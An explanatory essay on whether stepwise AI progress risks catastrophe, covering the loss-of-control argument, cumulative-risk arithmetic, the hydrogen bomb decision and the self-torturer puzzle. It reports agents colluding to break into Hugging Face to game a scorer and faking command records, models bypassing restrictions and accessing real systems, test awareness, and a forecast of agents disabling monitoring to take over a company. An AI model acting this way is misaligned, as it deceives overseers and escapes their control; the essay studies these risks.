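The most hopeful reply is that AI may help defenders more than attackers, which is most plausible in software. A company can use a new model to find flaws in its own code before criminals get access to anything as strong, and one update can then fix a flaw for millions of users. With enough time, defenders could remove most of the serious flaws in important programs.

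The encryption discoveries show both the advantage and its limits. Defenders learned of the weaknesses first, and replacement standards based on different mathematics already existed. The two companies now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, but governments are slower. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a presidential order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The National Security Agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a new standard can't protect data that has already been copied.

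Defence is harder in biology than in software. A software company can send out a repair overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, while a virus can spread without any of these. Even if AI shortened the search for a vaccine, people could still die for months before it was ready. Defenders would do better to stop the attack before it begins, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Screening works even if the attacker has an excellent AI model, as long as the model can't help them get round the companies.

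Another reply is that safeguards can separate good uses from bad ones. This works best when the dangerous knowledge is a small part of a subject and few honest people need it. A model can teach biology to millions of students and refuse to help anyone make a virus more contagious, with little effect on what the students learn. In computer security, far more honest users need the dangerous skill, so a developer does better to check who is asking and give the strongest tools only to people who protect important systems.

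These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are published or stolen, anyone with a copy can retrain it. Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars making an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models, but another developer could find the same weaknesses and make different choices. Safeguards also don't restrain a model's owner if the owner can switch them off.

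Bostrom proposed a third approach in 2002, which he called differential technological development. People would try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection is ready first. Replacing vulnerable encryption is a good example. Cryptographers developed replacement standards because they feared quantum computers, long before anyone had built one that could break RSA. Those standards were already available when AI found weaknesses in current cryptography.

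Favouring protective technology works when people can foresee a danger and the protection is a different technology from the threat. Sometimes they can avoid the danger altogether. Researchers had begun basic work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. In 2024 many of them publicly gave up the work and explained the danger. But general-purpose AI is both the threat and a leading source of protection. Someone who wants better vaccines or safer software quickly will want a better model to help, and buying it pays for the next step in AI development. Nielsen, who favours protective technology, admits that he struggles with this in his own work.

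### The hydrogen bomb decision

People who worry about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. The hydrogen bomb is a good test of that comparison because the US government asked scientists whether to develop it before anyone knew how to build one.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission met to consider a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired their panel, the General Advisory Committee. All eight members present advised against the programme. Six thought the United States should never build the bomb, which they feared could become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped that refusing would set an example, and thought the existing US atomic bombs would be enough to respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

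The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to make the refusal conditional. The United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. Fermi and Rabi thought other countries could detect a test from outside, so they would probably catch a country that broke the pledge when it ran a test.

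In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and in November 1952 the United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Oppenheimer later said the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The moral objections had not changed, but they had less force once the bomb looked feasible.

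Nobody tried Fermi and Rabi's proposal, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later thought Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. He may have been right about unilateral restraint, but a pledge that could be checked by detecting tests would have required less trust.

The most important difference between AI and the hydrogen bomb is that the steps before the endpoint can be useful in themselves. A half-finished hydrogen bomb was of almost no use to anyone outside the weapons programme, so the committee could recommend stopping without depriving patients of a treatment or customers of a product. An AI developer that refuses a step may give up real benefits, as well as the revenue that would pay for the next step.

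What the committee refused was also fairly well defined. Even so, it supported work on a "booster", which used a small amount of fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more powerful. The line between acceptable and unacceptable work was a little blurred even for a weapon with distinctive physics, and it will be much harder to draw for a series of general-purpose models, each somewhat better than the last at medicine, programming and finding weaknesses.

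But useful intermediate products also make stopping partway more attractive. If developers stopped now, people would still have today's AI models, whereas the United States would have had little to show for its money if it had abandoned the hydrogen bomb halfway.

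## Whether the path ends in loss of control

Loss of control is the event or gradual process by which people lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems. The argument about uncontrollable systems concerns AI that, unlike a hydrogen bomb, could do great harm without anyone ordering its use. For the endpoint argument to hold, loss of control must be likely enough, if step-by-step progress continues, to outweigh the benefits of that progress.

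People use "loss of control" for very different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions in law and research. They found no agreement on how capable the system must be or on whether people could regain control afterwards. They propose three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but not impossible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Everyone agrees that deviations happen, but people disagree about whether they are early signs of the other two.

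### The argument in order

1. AI systems can come to exceed people in the abilities that matter for control.
2. Training may give these systems goals that nobody intended.
3. Many different goals would give a capable system reason to resist correction.
4. So people will keep control only if their means of control keep pace with the systems' capability.

The abilities in the first premise include planning, persuading people and finding flaws in software. A system doesn't have to be better than people at everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a more limited system can also be hard to control if people use it widely enough or connect it to important decisions.

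The ability to do AI research may matter most, because a system that could do it alone could improve all the other abilities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Full automation has probably not arrived. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

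The second premise comes from how developers build these systems. They train a language model by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers score well, rather than writing a goal into it. More than one goal could produce the same high scores, and greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. But the thesis establishes only that a brilliant system with terrible goals is possible, not how often training would produce one.

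Yudkowsky and Soares think training would almost always produce an uncontrollable system. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but ended up with people who like ice cream. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call this a poor comparison because evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent acts directly on every connection in the network. They think upbringing is a closer parallel. Someone raised in a culture where everybody condemns lending at interest, for example, will very likely condemn it too.

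This is a good reason to expect AI systems to reflect their training. It is less reassuring if the training rewards the wrong thing, as it does when the grader can't distinguish a program that works from one that only passes the tests. The resulting goals can be dangerous even if they are familiar human ones. One commenter on the essay observed that a single human who became superintelligent would also be a serious risk, probably through ordinary selfishness.

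The third premise, instrumental convergence, is the theory behind the paperclip example. Whatever a system's goal, having more resources and staying switched on usually help it reach that goal. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power. A system that prioritized obeying an instruction to stop over making paperclips would have no reason to resist that instruction.

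Developers can try to train out a system's resistance to human control. Anthropic found in earlier tests that leading models sometimes took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, and it has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The hardest question in the argument is whether such training would still work in a system much more capable than its trainers.

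### How control can fall behind without a jump

The argument that AI progress could end in loss of control doesn't depend on a sudden leap, in which a harmless program becomes a superintelligence overnight. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a capability-control gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) is people's combined ability to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens, even if both change smoothly.

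Suppose capability and control could be measured on the same scale. Capability is the difficulty of the hardest plan AI systems could carry out against people's wishes, and control is the difficulty of the hardest such plan people could reliably detect and stop. Suppose also that capability starts at 10 and doubles every year, while control starts at 30 and rises by 10 a year.

| Year | Capability | Control | Margin of control |
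|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | −20 |

Control improves every year, and in the first year the margin between control and capability doesn't shrink. Someone reviewing safety at the end of that year would have reason to be satisfied. Two years later people have lost control, even though capability has kept doubling at the same rate throughout.

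Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that no such scale exists. They also acknowledge that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. The result also depends entirely on the growth rates. If control doubled every year as well, people would stay ahead permanently. That is conceivable, because developers can use AI to monitor other AI.

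Barnett and colleagues see gradual progress as the main reason for optimism. Cars and planes became safer because engineers built them, watched them fail and fixed the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares say this won't work for superintelligence, because the final test comes when the system is already strong enough to defeat humanity, and people get only one try. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, for example, but it couldn't take over the world either. They say AI systems will pass through this range too, and people can correct problems as they go. They point out that language models became far more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

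In the invented example, years one and two are that stretch. They help only if their failures are visible and have the same causes as the failures that would come later. A plane crash is visible, and engineers can learn something about large planes from a cracked wing on a small one. If an AI system can recognise when people are watching it, developers may not see the failures that matter.

### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

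In the example, control fails in a particular year, but a catastrophe might not have such a moment. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis, which is the usual one, is that the catastrophe comes from an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of lesser harms wears down society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

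The lesser harms are those that researchers usually call social risks and treat as a separate subject, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. For example, AI-written propaganda could leave voters unable to agree on who won an election, and repeated attacks on banks and hospitals could make people distrust both. If a severe but ordinary epidemic then arrived, half the population might ignore the health authorities. Kasirzadeh argues that such failures make each other worse, so assessing each on its own would understate the danger.

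In this scenario, no single system has to be uncontrollable. Operators could switch off any of the models involved, and each model might do exactly what its user asked. Proving that a new model is obedient would therefore address much of the decisive risk but very little of the accumulative risk.

Irreversibility is the difficult part of the hypothesis. Societies have rebuilt after terrible wars and plagues, and people live in many places under very different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it is hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

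Gradual loss of control is more plausible when it ends in dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people handing over important decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back, perhaps while remaining prosperous. If a government let AI run its tax system for 20 years, it might no longer employ anyone who knew how to run it. The government could still recover if it were able to train new staff or buy a different system, so the loss would be permanent only if such alternatives disappeared too.

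### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence about control so far comes from July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own with software tools. OpenAI had given hacking exercises to tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

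Faults in the benchmark gave many of the agents an impossible exercise. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and mostly attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

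Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments that would help the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them small trials. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they expected it to help the group.

The incident supports the second and third premises in a limited form. The agents cooperated against the scorer, though nobody intended them to. Their aim was only to pass a test, but in trying to beat the scorer they sought access, information and ways to disguise what they had done, which are subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts.

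There is much less evidence that the agents had goals beyond the test. In every case METR saw where they discussed altering transcripts, they were trying to fool the scorer, not a human. The incident also didn't properly test whether they would resist being switched off. Most of the runs ended abruptly on July 12, probably because an outside process stopped them. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, some noticed they had lost access and decided to wait.

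METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the most important questions, such as whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI to read most of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, was much more alarmed. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In August she expected that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then disable the monitoring, recruit each new model and gradually take over the company's AI development, while governments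 and armies came to depend on the results.

Cotra says this is her personal view. The first part is a forecast of what agents could do, which people can check by the end of February. The later parts are a chain of possibilities, and the company's staff would have a chance to notice at each step. She replies that the July agents weren't trying to deceive people, and that a group that was trying might not leave such a clear warning.

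Amodei made a similar forecast in September. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers, and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capability improves while alignment doesn't. How realistic that assumption is depends on how quickly developers can fix faults of this kind.

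### Anthropic's incidents and test results

Anthropic's models have behaved in similar ways, with less serious results. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute set for Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

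In four other incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems after being wrongly told that it was in a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. These cases are weaker evidence of bad goals than the Hugging Face attack, because attacking a target believed to be imaginary is different from knowingly attacking a real one, such as a hospital. They are also rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

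Milder failures also occur outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. An overeager assistant would do these things as readily as one with a hidden agenda, and nothing in these cases suggests a hidden agenda. But overeagerness becomes more dangerous as the assistant gets better at bypassing restrictions.

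These incidents changed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Earlier assessments called the risk very low, but Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) rates it as low.

The November results for Mythos 5.2 were better in one important respect. Help Net Security reported that month that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Barnett and colleagues would predict this improvement. Developers found a fault, worked on it, and greatly reduced it within a few months, even though the newer model was more capable.

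The improvement is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 is also better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure based on the model's internal activity. By that measure, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This is a looser standard, because a model can consider the possibility without changing what it does.

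A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as drivers slow down for a speed camera, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Recognising a test doesn't prove deceit, since the model might have behaved the same way anyway. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, awareness of tests changes the model's behaviour. Without one, the 3.1% might be close to the true rate or well below it.

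Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour without anyone noticing, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models is good evidence about a slightly better model, but much weaker evidence about a system that outperforms its testers.

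### What the sceptics say

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable because it fits anything an AI does: bad behavior confirms it, and good behavior can be explained as role-playing. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, which is logically possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly any of them have found it planning to kill everyone.

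They also say that all the behaviours Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of alien motives are recognisably human, including blackmail in a test, cheating at coding and antisemitic outbursts. They therefore think the most plausible dangers are ones with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

The charge is fair against anyone who treats both friendly and hostile behaviour as confirmation. It is less damaging to the four-part argument, which has testable consequences. If instrumental convergence is right, capable agents with a difficult goal should sometimes seek access they don't need for the intended solution and try to hide what they have done. Eight months after the essay appeared, hundreds of agents did both. But this was reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues had called a plausible danger, so they can also cite the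 incident in support of their view.

The two sides predict different things. If iteration works, each kind of misbehaviour should become rarer after developers discover it, even in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training will mostly teach models to recognise when they need to behave well. The sandbox results favour iteration, but they aren't decisive, mainly because of the figures on test awareness.

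Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence is not the same as power. They say companies and governments adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are costly, and a system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. A system that misread instructions as badly as the paperclip maximiser would fail long before it controlled anything important. People could also restrain AI systems with ordinary measures such as audits, fail-safes and strict limits on access.

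Ordinary precautions probably would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since the agents communicated through a shared software store that nobody had designed to keep them apart. But nobody had decided to trust the agents with access to Hugging Face; they found working credentials on the internet and used them. Slow adoption also offers little protection inside AI companies, which are the quickest to adopt their own products. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at research for internal use.

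Stix and colleagues also focus on access but reach the opposite conclusion. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more important roles with fewer restrictions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a system has enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. Either misalignment or a malfunction could trigger it, and solving alignment would not rule out a malfunction.

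As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, LeCun holds that everyone will have an AI assistant that filters out manipulation by other AIs, like a spam filter, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. These conditions would help against one rogue system among many that obey their users. They would help less if the others were copies of the same model with the same fault, and in July agents from two OpenAI models joined the same attack.

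Yampolskiy sets too high a standard for AI safety. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine because it would require immensely complex software that never had a single bug. Airlines are very safe even though their software has always had bugs. They can tolerate some bugs because one crash doesn't bring down every plane. People could also tolerate bugs in AI if they could recover from any single failure.

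Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risk very small, partly because current models fail in ways that researchers can learn from. He says slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. If he is right, the incidents of 2026 are warnings that can also help developers reduce the risk, provided they take the time to study them.

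### Why the probability estimates differ so much

In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Yudkowsky considers disaster close to certain if developers rush ahead. Barnett and colleagues think there is no good evidence for either prediction. People who know the technology well disagree, so more expertise alone won't settle the question.

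AI researchers' estimates of this risk are middling and depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked one group how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked another group about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Many of the researchers evidently had no settled number, and they answered before AI agents could do most of what they can do now.

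In more recent interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of 25 researchers put automated AI research among the gravest risks. The team had invited 182 researchers, and some of the 25 who accepted had been recommended by earlier participants. People who worry about automated AI research may be more willing to spend an hour talking about it, so the interviews can't replace a survey. They show that the worry is common among people who work on the subject, but they don't estimate how probable a catastrophe is.

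Part of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some estimate the chance of an AI takeover and others the chance of extinction, and either could happen without the other. The estimates also cover different periods, from three years to a century, and some assume that developers behave well. If companies aren't careful enough in practice, Amodei and Christiano could both be right, Amodei that careful companies would make the risk very small and Christiano that the actual risk is high.

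Much of the remaining disagreement about the risk comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose catastrophe requires four things to be true: AI becomes capable enough, training gives it bad goals, it resists correction, and people fail to contain it. Someone who gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 66% overall. Someone who gives each 40% gets less than 3%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of about 25, even though their estimates for each condition differ by a little over a factor of two.

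No one has built a superintelligence, so people also reason from comparisons, and they choose different ones. Some see AI as the latest in a series of technologies and recall that people brought cars and planes under control, while others see it as a more capable rival and recall what humans did to other species. Both groups can cite events of 2026, but those events haven't yet settled which comparison to use. Most of these estimates also cover the whole path, not the next release a developer has to decide on.

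## How small risks add up over many steps

It is hard to infer the risk of a single release from an estimate for the whole path, and judging the path by one release can be misleading. A company might put the chance that its next model destroys civilisation at 2% and decide to go ahead. It will probably accept the same risk next time for the same reasons, and other companies can reason the same way.

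The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström writes that if Altman treated 2% as acceptable for GPT-5 alone, the same would presumably apply to GPT-6 and GPT-7, and to each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, each with a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival.

### The arithmetic

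Cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens at least once over a series of steps. It is easiest to calculate from the chance that nothing goes wrong. If each step carries a risk p, the probability of getting through one step without a catastrophe is 1 − p, through two is (1 − p)², and through n is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
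|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1% |

If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk first passes 50% at the 35th release. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would require a risk of only about 1 in 1,700 per release.

The formula applies when each step carries the same risk, given that the earlier steps went well. If developers started at 2% and halved the risk at each step, the total would never reach 4%, however many steps they took. If the risk instead doubled each time from 2%, the total would pass 50% at the fifth step. So whether the risk is rising or falling can matter more than its current size.

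Some risks don't add up over repeated steps. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists could not completely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and we now know it was impossible. Whether that kind of bomb could ignite the air was a fixed fact of physics, so if the first test didn't do it, a hundred more tests of the same bomb would add no further risk of ignition. Risk adds up when each step brings a new chance of failure, as each more capable AI model may.

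The number of releases is also a rough measure. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If it had skipped Mythos 5.1, it would have made one release instead of two, but capability would have increased by the same amount and the risk might have been no lower. A figure of 2% per release therefore means little without specifying how much capability a release adds.

Benefits accumulate as well, so cumulative risk alone doesn't refute the stepwise argument. If the benefit of one release outweighed a 2% chance of losing everything, the benefits of 35 such releases would outweigh a 51% chance, because expected benefits and expected losses grow in the same proportion. Most people would refuse a 51% chance of extinction whatever products came with it. They should then conclude that 2% was already too much for one release, unless that release was far more valuable than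 the others. A company that considers one release at a time can easily miss this, because a 2% risk feels small and the company never has to approve the 51% risk.

### Risk per step and risk per month

A step hazard is the risk of moving to a more capable system, however long the move takes. If a new model would try to escape the first time anyone ran it, waiting a year to run it would not alone make it safer. A state hazard is the risk people run for each month they spend at a given level of capability. Criminals could use an existing model to attack a water system in any month, so the total risk grows with time even if nobody builds anything new.

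The formula for cumulative risk also applies to state hazards, with months in place of steps. A risk of 0.1% a month comes to about 1.2% over a year and 2.4% over two years.

Delay affects the two hazards differently. Suppose the next model would carry a 5% risk if a company ran it now, and 3% if the company first spent a year on safety work. With a state hazard of 0.1% a month, the year of waiting adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk and removes 2, so it is worthwhile. With a state hazard of 0.3% a month, it adds about 3.5 points, and waiting looks like a mistake. But this second calculation assumes that the new model would remove the monthly risk, perhaps by helping to defend the water system. If the model only gave the criminals a better tool, running it sooner would expose people to a higher monthly risk sooner.

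### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a problem with accepting one small step after another. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the device 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, with neighbouring settings so close that he can't feel the difference. Once a week he may try out all the settings, but he must then return to his own and decide whether to move up by one. Each increase earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

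Each move up adds no pain he can notice, so every week he prefers to take the money. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

The man prefers each setting to the one before it, but he prefers the lowest setting to the highest. His preferences are therefore intransitive, meaning that they form a circle, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst. Quinn thought most people were like him in some way. One more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't change anyone's figure, but a great many bites will change it.

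One solution is for the self-torturer to make a plan and stick to it. He might decide at the start to stop at setting 100, with $1 million, and refuse to reconsider when he gets there. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks a rational planner considers how he will see things at the end, and so avoids changes of plan he would come to regret. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further, saying that a rational person follows whatever way of deciding serves him best overall, even if it sometimes requires a choice that looks worse at the time.

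The plan is hard to keep at setting 100, because the man can see that setting 101 feels the same and pays $10,000 more, and he can revise his plan whenever he likes. AI companies that write their own stopping rules are in a similar position. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is voluntary and already in its third version. A revision may well be an improvement, but a company that can rewrite its rule when it reaches the limit has to rely on its own resolve. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without relying on his.

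Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue instead that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, illustrate this solution with an example. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call the pain moderate 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% of the time at the next, and slight otherwise. He can't feel the difference on any one occasion, but the record gives him good reason to expect slightly more pain at the higher setting. At some point the extra pain will matter more to him than the extra money, and he should stop there.

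AI developers can look for small differences in the same way. A tester who runs thousands of scenarios might find that a new model breaks its restrictions slightly more often than the old one, which nobody could learn from a single conversation.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that no amount of measurement would solve another version of the puzzle. They imagine a smoker whose cigarettes each carry a tiny, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer. Every cigarette offers the same trade-off, so there is no tipping point to find. If the first is worth the risk, so is the ten-thousandth, yet the smoker does not think a lifetime of smoking is worth lung cancer.

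Their own solution is that many of our aims are vague. No single hour of work determines whether someone writes a good book, and no single second of browsing the web prevents anyone from finishing a memo. People with such an aim are permitted to pass up what would be best at a particular moment, and they act rationally if they use that permission often enough. So the self-torturer doesn't need a plan to stop at 100, as long as he stops somewhere reasonable.

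The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) disputes this, arguing that the interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. Another post on the same blog points out that money is worth less to people the more they have. The first few payments may therefore be worth the pain even if a long series is not, and a person could sensibly take those few and stop. Supporters of stopping partway with AI hope for the same pattern.

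Another mistake is to defend each step by saying that it makes no noticeable difference. In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) considers 1,000 people who can each turn up a "discomfort machine" by one level. The machine is attached to a victim who can't tell neighbouring levels apart. Each person might say that one more level does no harm and is therefore permissible.

Elga compares two lotteries. One gives the victim a random level from 0 to 999, and the other a random level from 1 to 1,000. The second lottery is the first with every level raised by one. So if no single increase makes the victim worse off, and it is permissible to do whatever makes nobody worse off, then it is permissible to swap the first lottery for the second. But levels 1 to 999 are equally likely in both, so the swap only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible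 discomfort, which is obviously worse for the victim. So either some increase does make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A developer who says that its release adds no noticeable danger has the same problem, because every developer could say this about every release until the danger was enormous.

AI differs from Quinn's device in how the harm may arrive. The self-torturer can sample the highest setting on any free day and go back, and his pain increases slowly enough to warn him. This gradual harm is fairly close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which lesser harms wear a society down over time. An AI takeover could instead happen all at once, at a step nobody can identify in advance, and nobody can sample a superintelligence before building one. The smoker is a better comparison for a takeover, although each cigarette carries the same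 risk, while each new AI model may carry more than the last.

### A ladder in the dark

In a parable quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. The rungs pay $10 billion, then $50 billion, $250 billion and $1.25 trillion. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, but nobody knows which rung is the top one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die," though they admit they are not at all sure the next rung is the fatal one.

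The payments make the ladder worse than the self-torturer's case. Each extra $10,000 means less to him as he grows richer, which gives him a reason to stop. On the ladder, each payment is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the temptation is greatest just before the end. The explosion also kills people who were never on the ladder and received none of the money.

The parable assumes that one rung is fatal. *Transformer*'s reviewer agrees that people must stop at some point unless they learn to make advanced AI safe, but complains that the book doesn't satisfactorily explain why a superintelligence with alien goals would necessarily exterminate humanity. Someone who thinks the top rung might be dangerous rather than fatal can still use the parable, but can't conclude from it that everyone predictably dies.

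It also assumes that climbers learn nothing on the way up. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* questions this. Its author expects many competing AIs to improve over several years, which would give companies some time to catch them when they are just starting to become dangerous. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, a single AI goes from safe to dangerous at a specific moment because an invented technique makes it much smarter. The review calls that technique an unjustified assumption.

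A comment in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because people must still apply what they learned from failures they survived to one that "kills the observer". This is true, but gradual progress does make those lessons more likely to apply, since the last safe step would be very similar to the fatal one. People still wouldn't know which step was the last safe one.

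### What a safe record means

If the companies have taken five steps and nothing has gone wrong, whether this should reassure them depends on what they believed beforehand about the risks of the whole series of steps.

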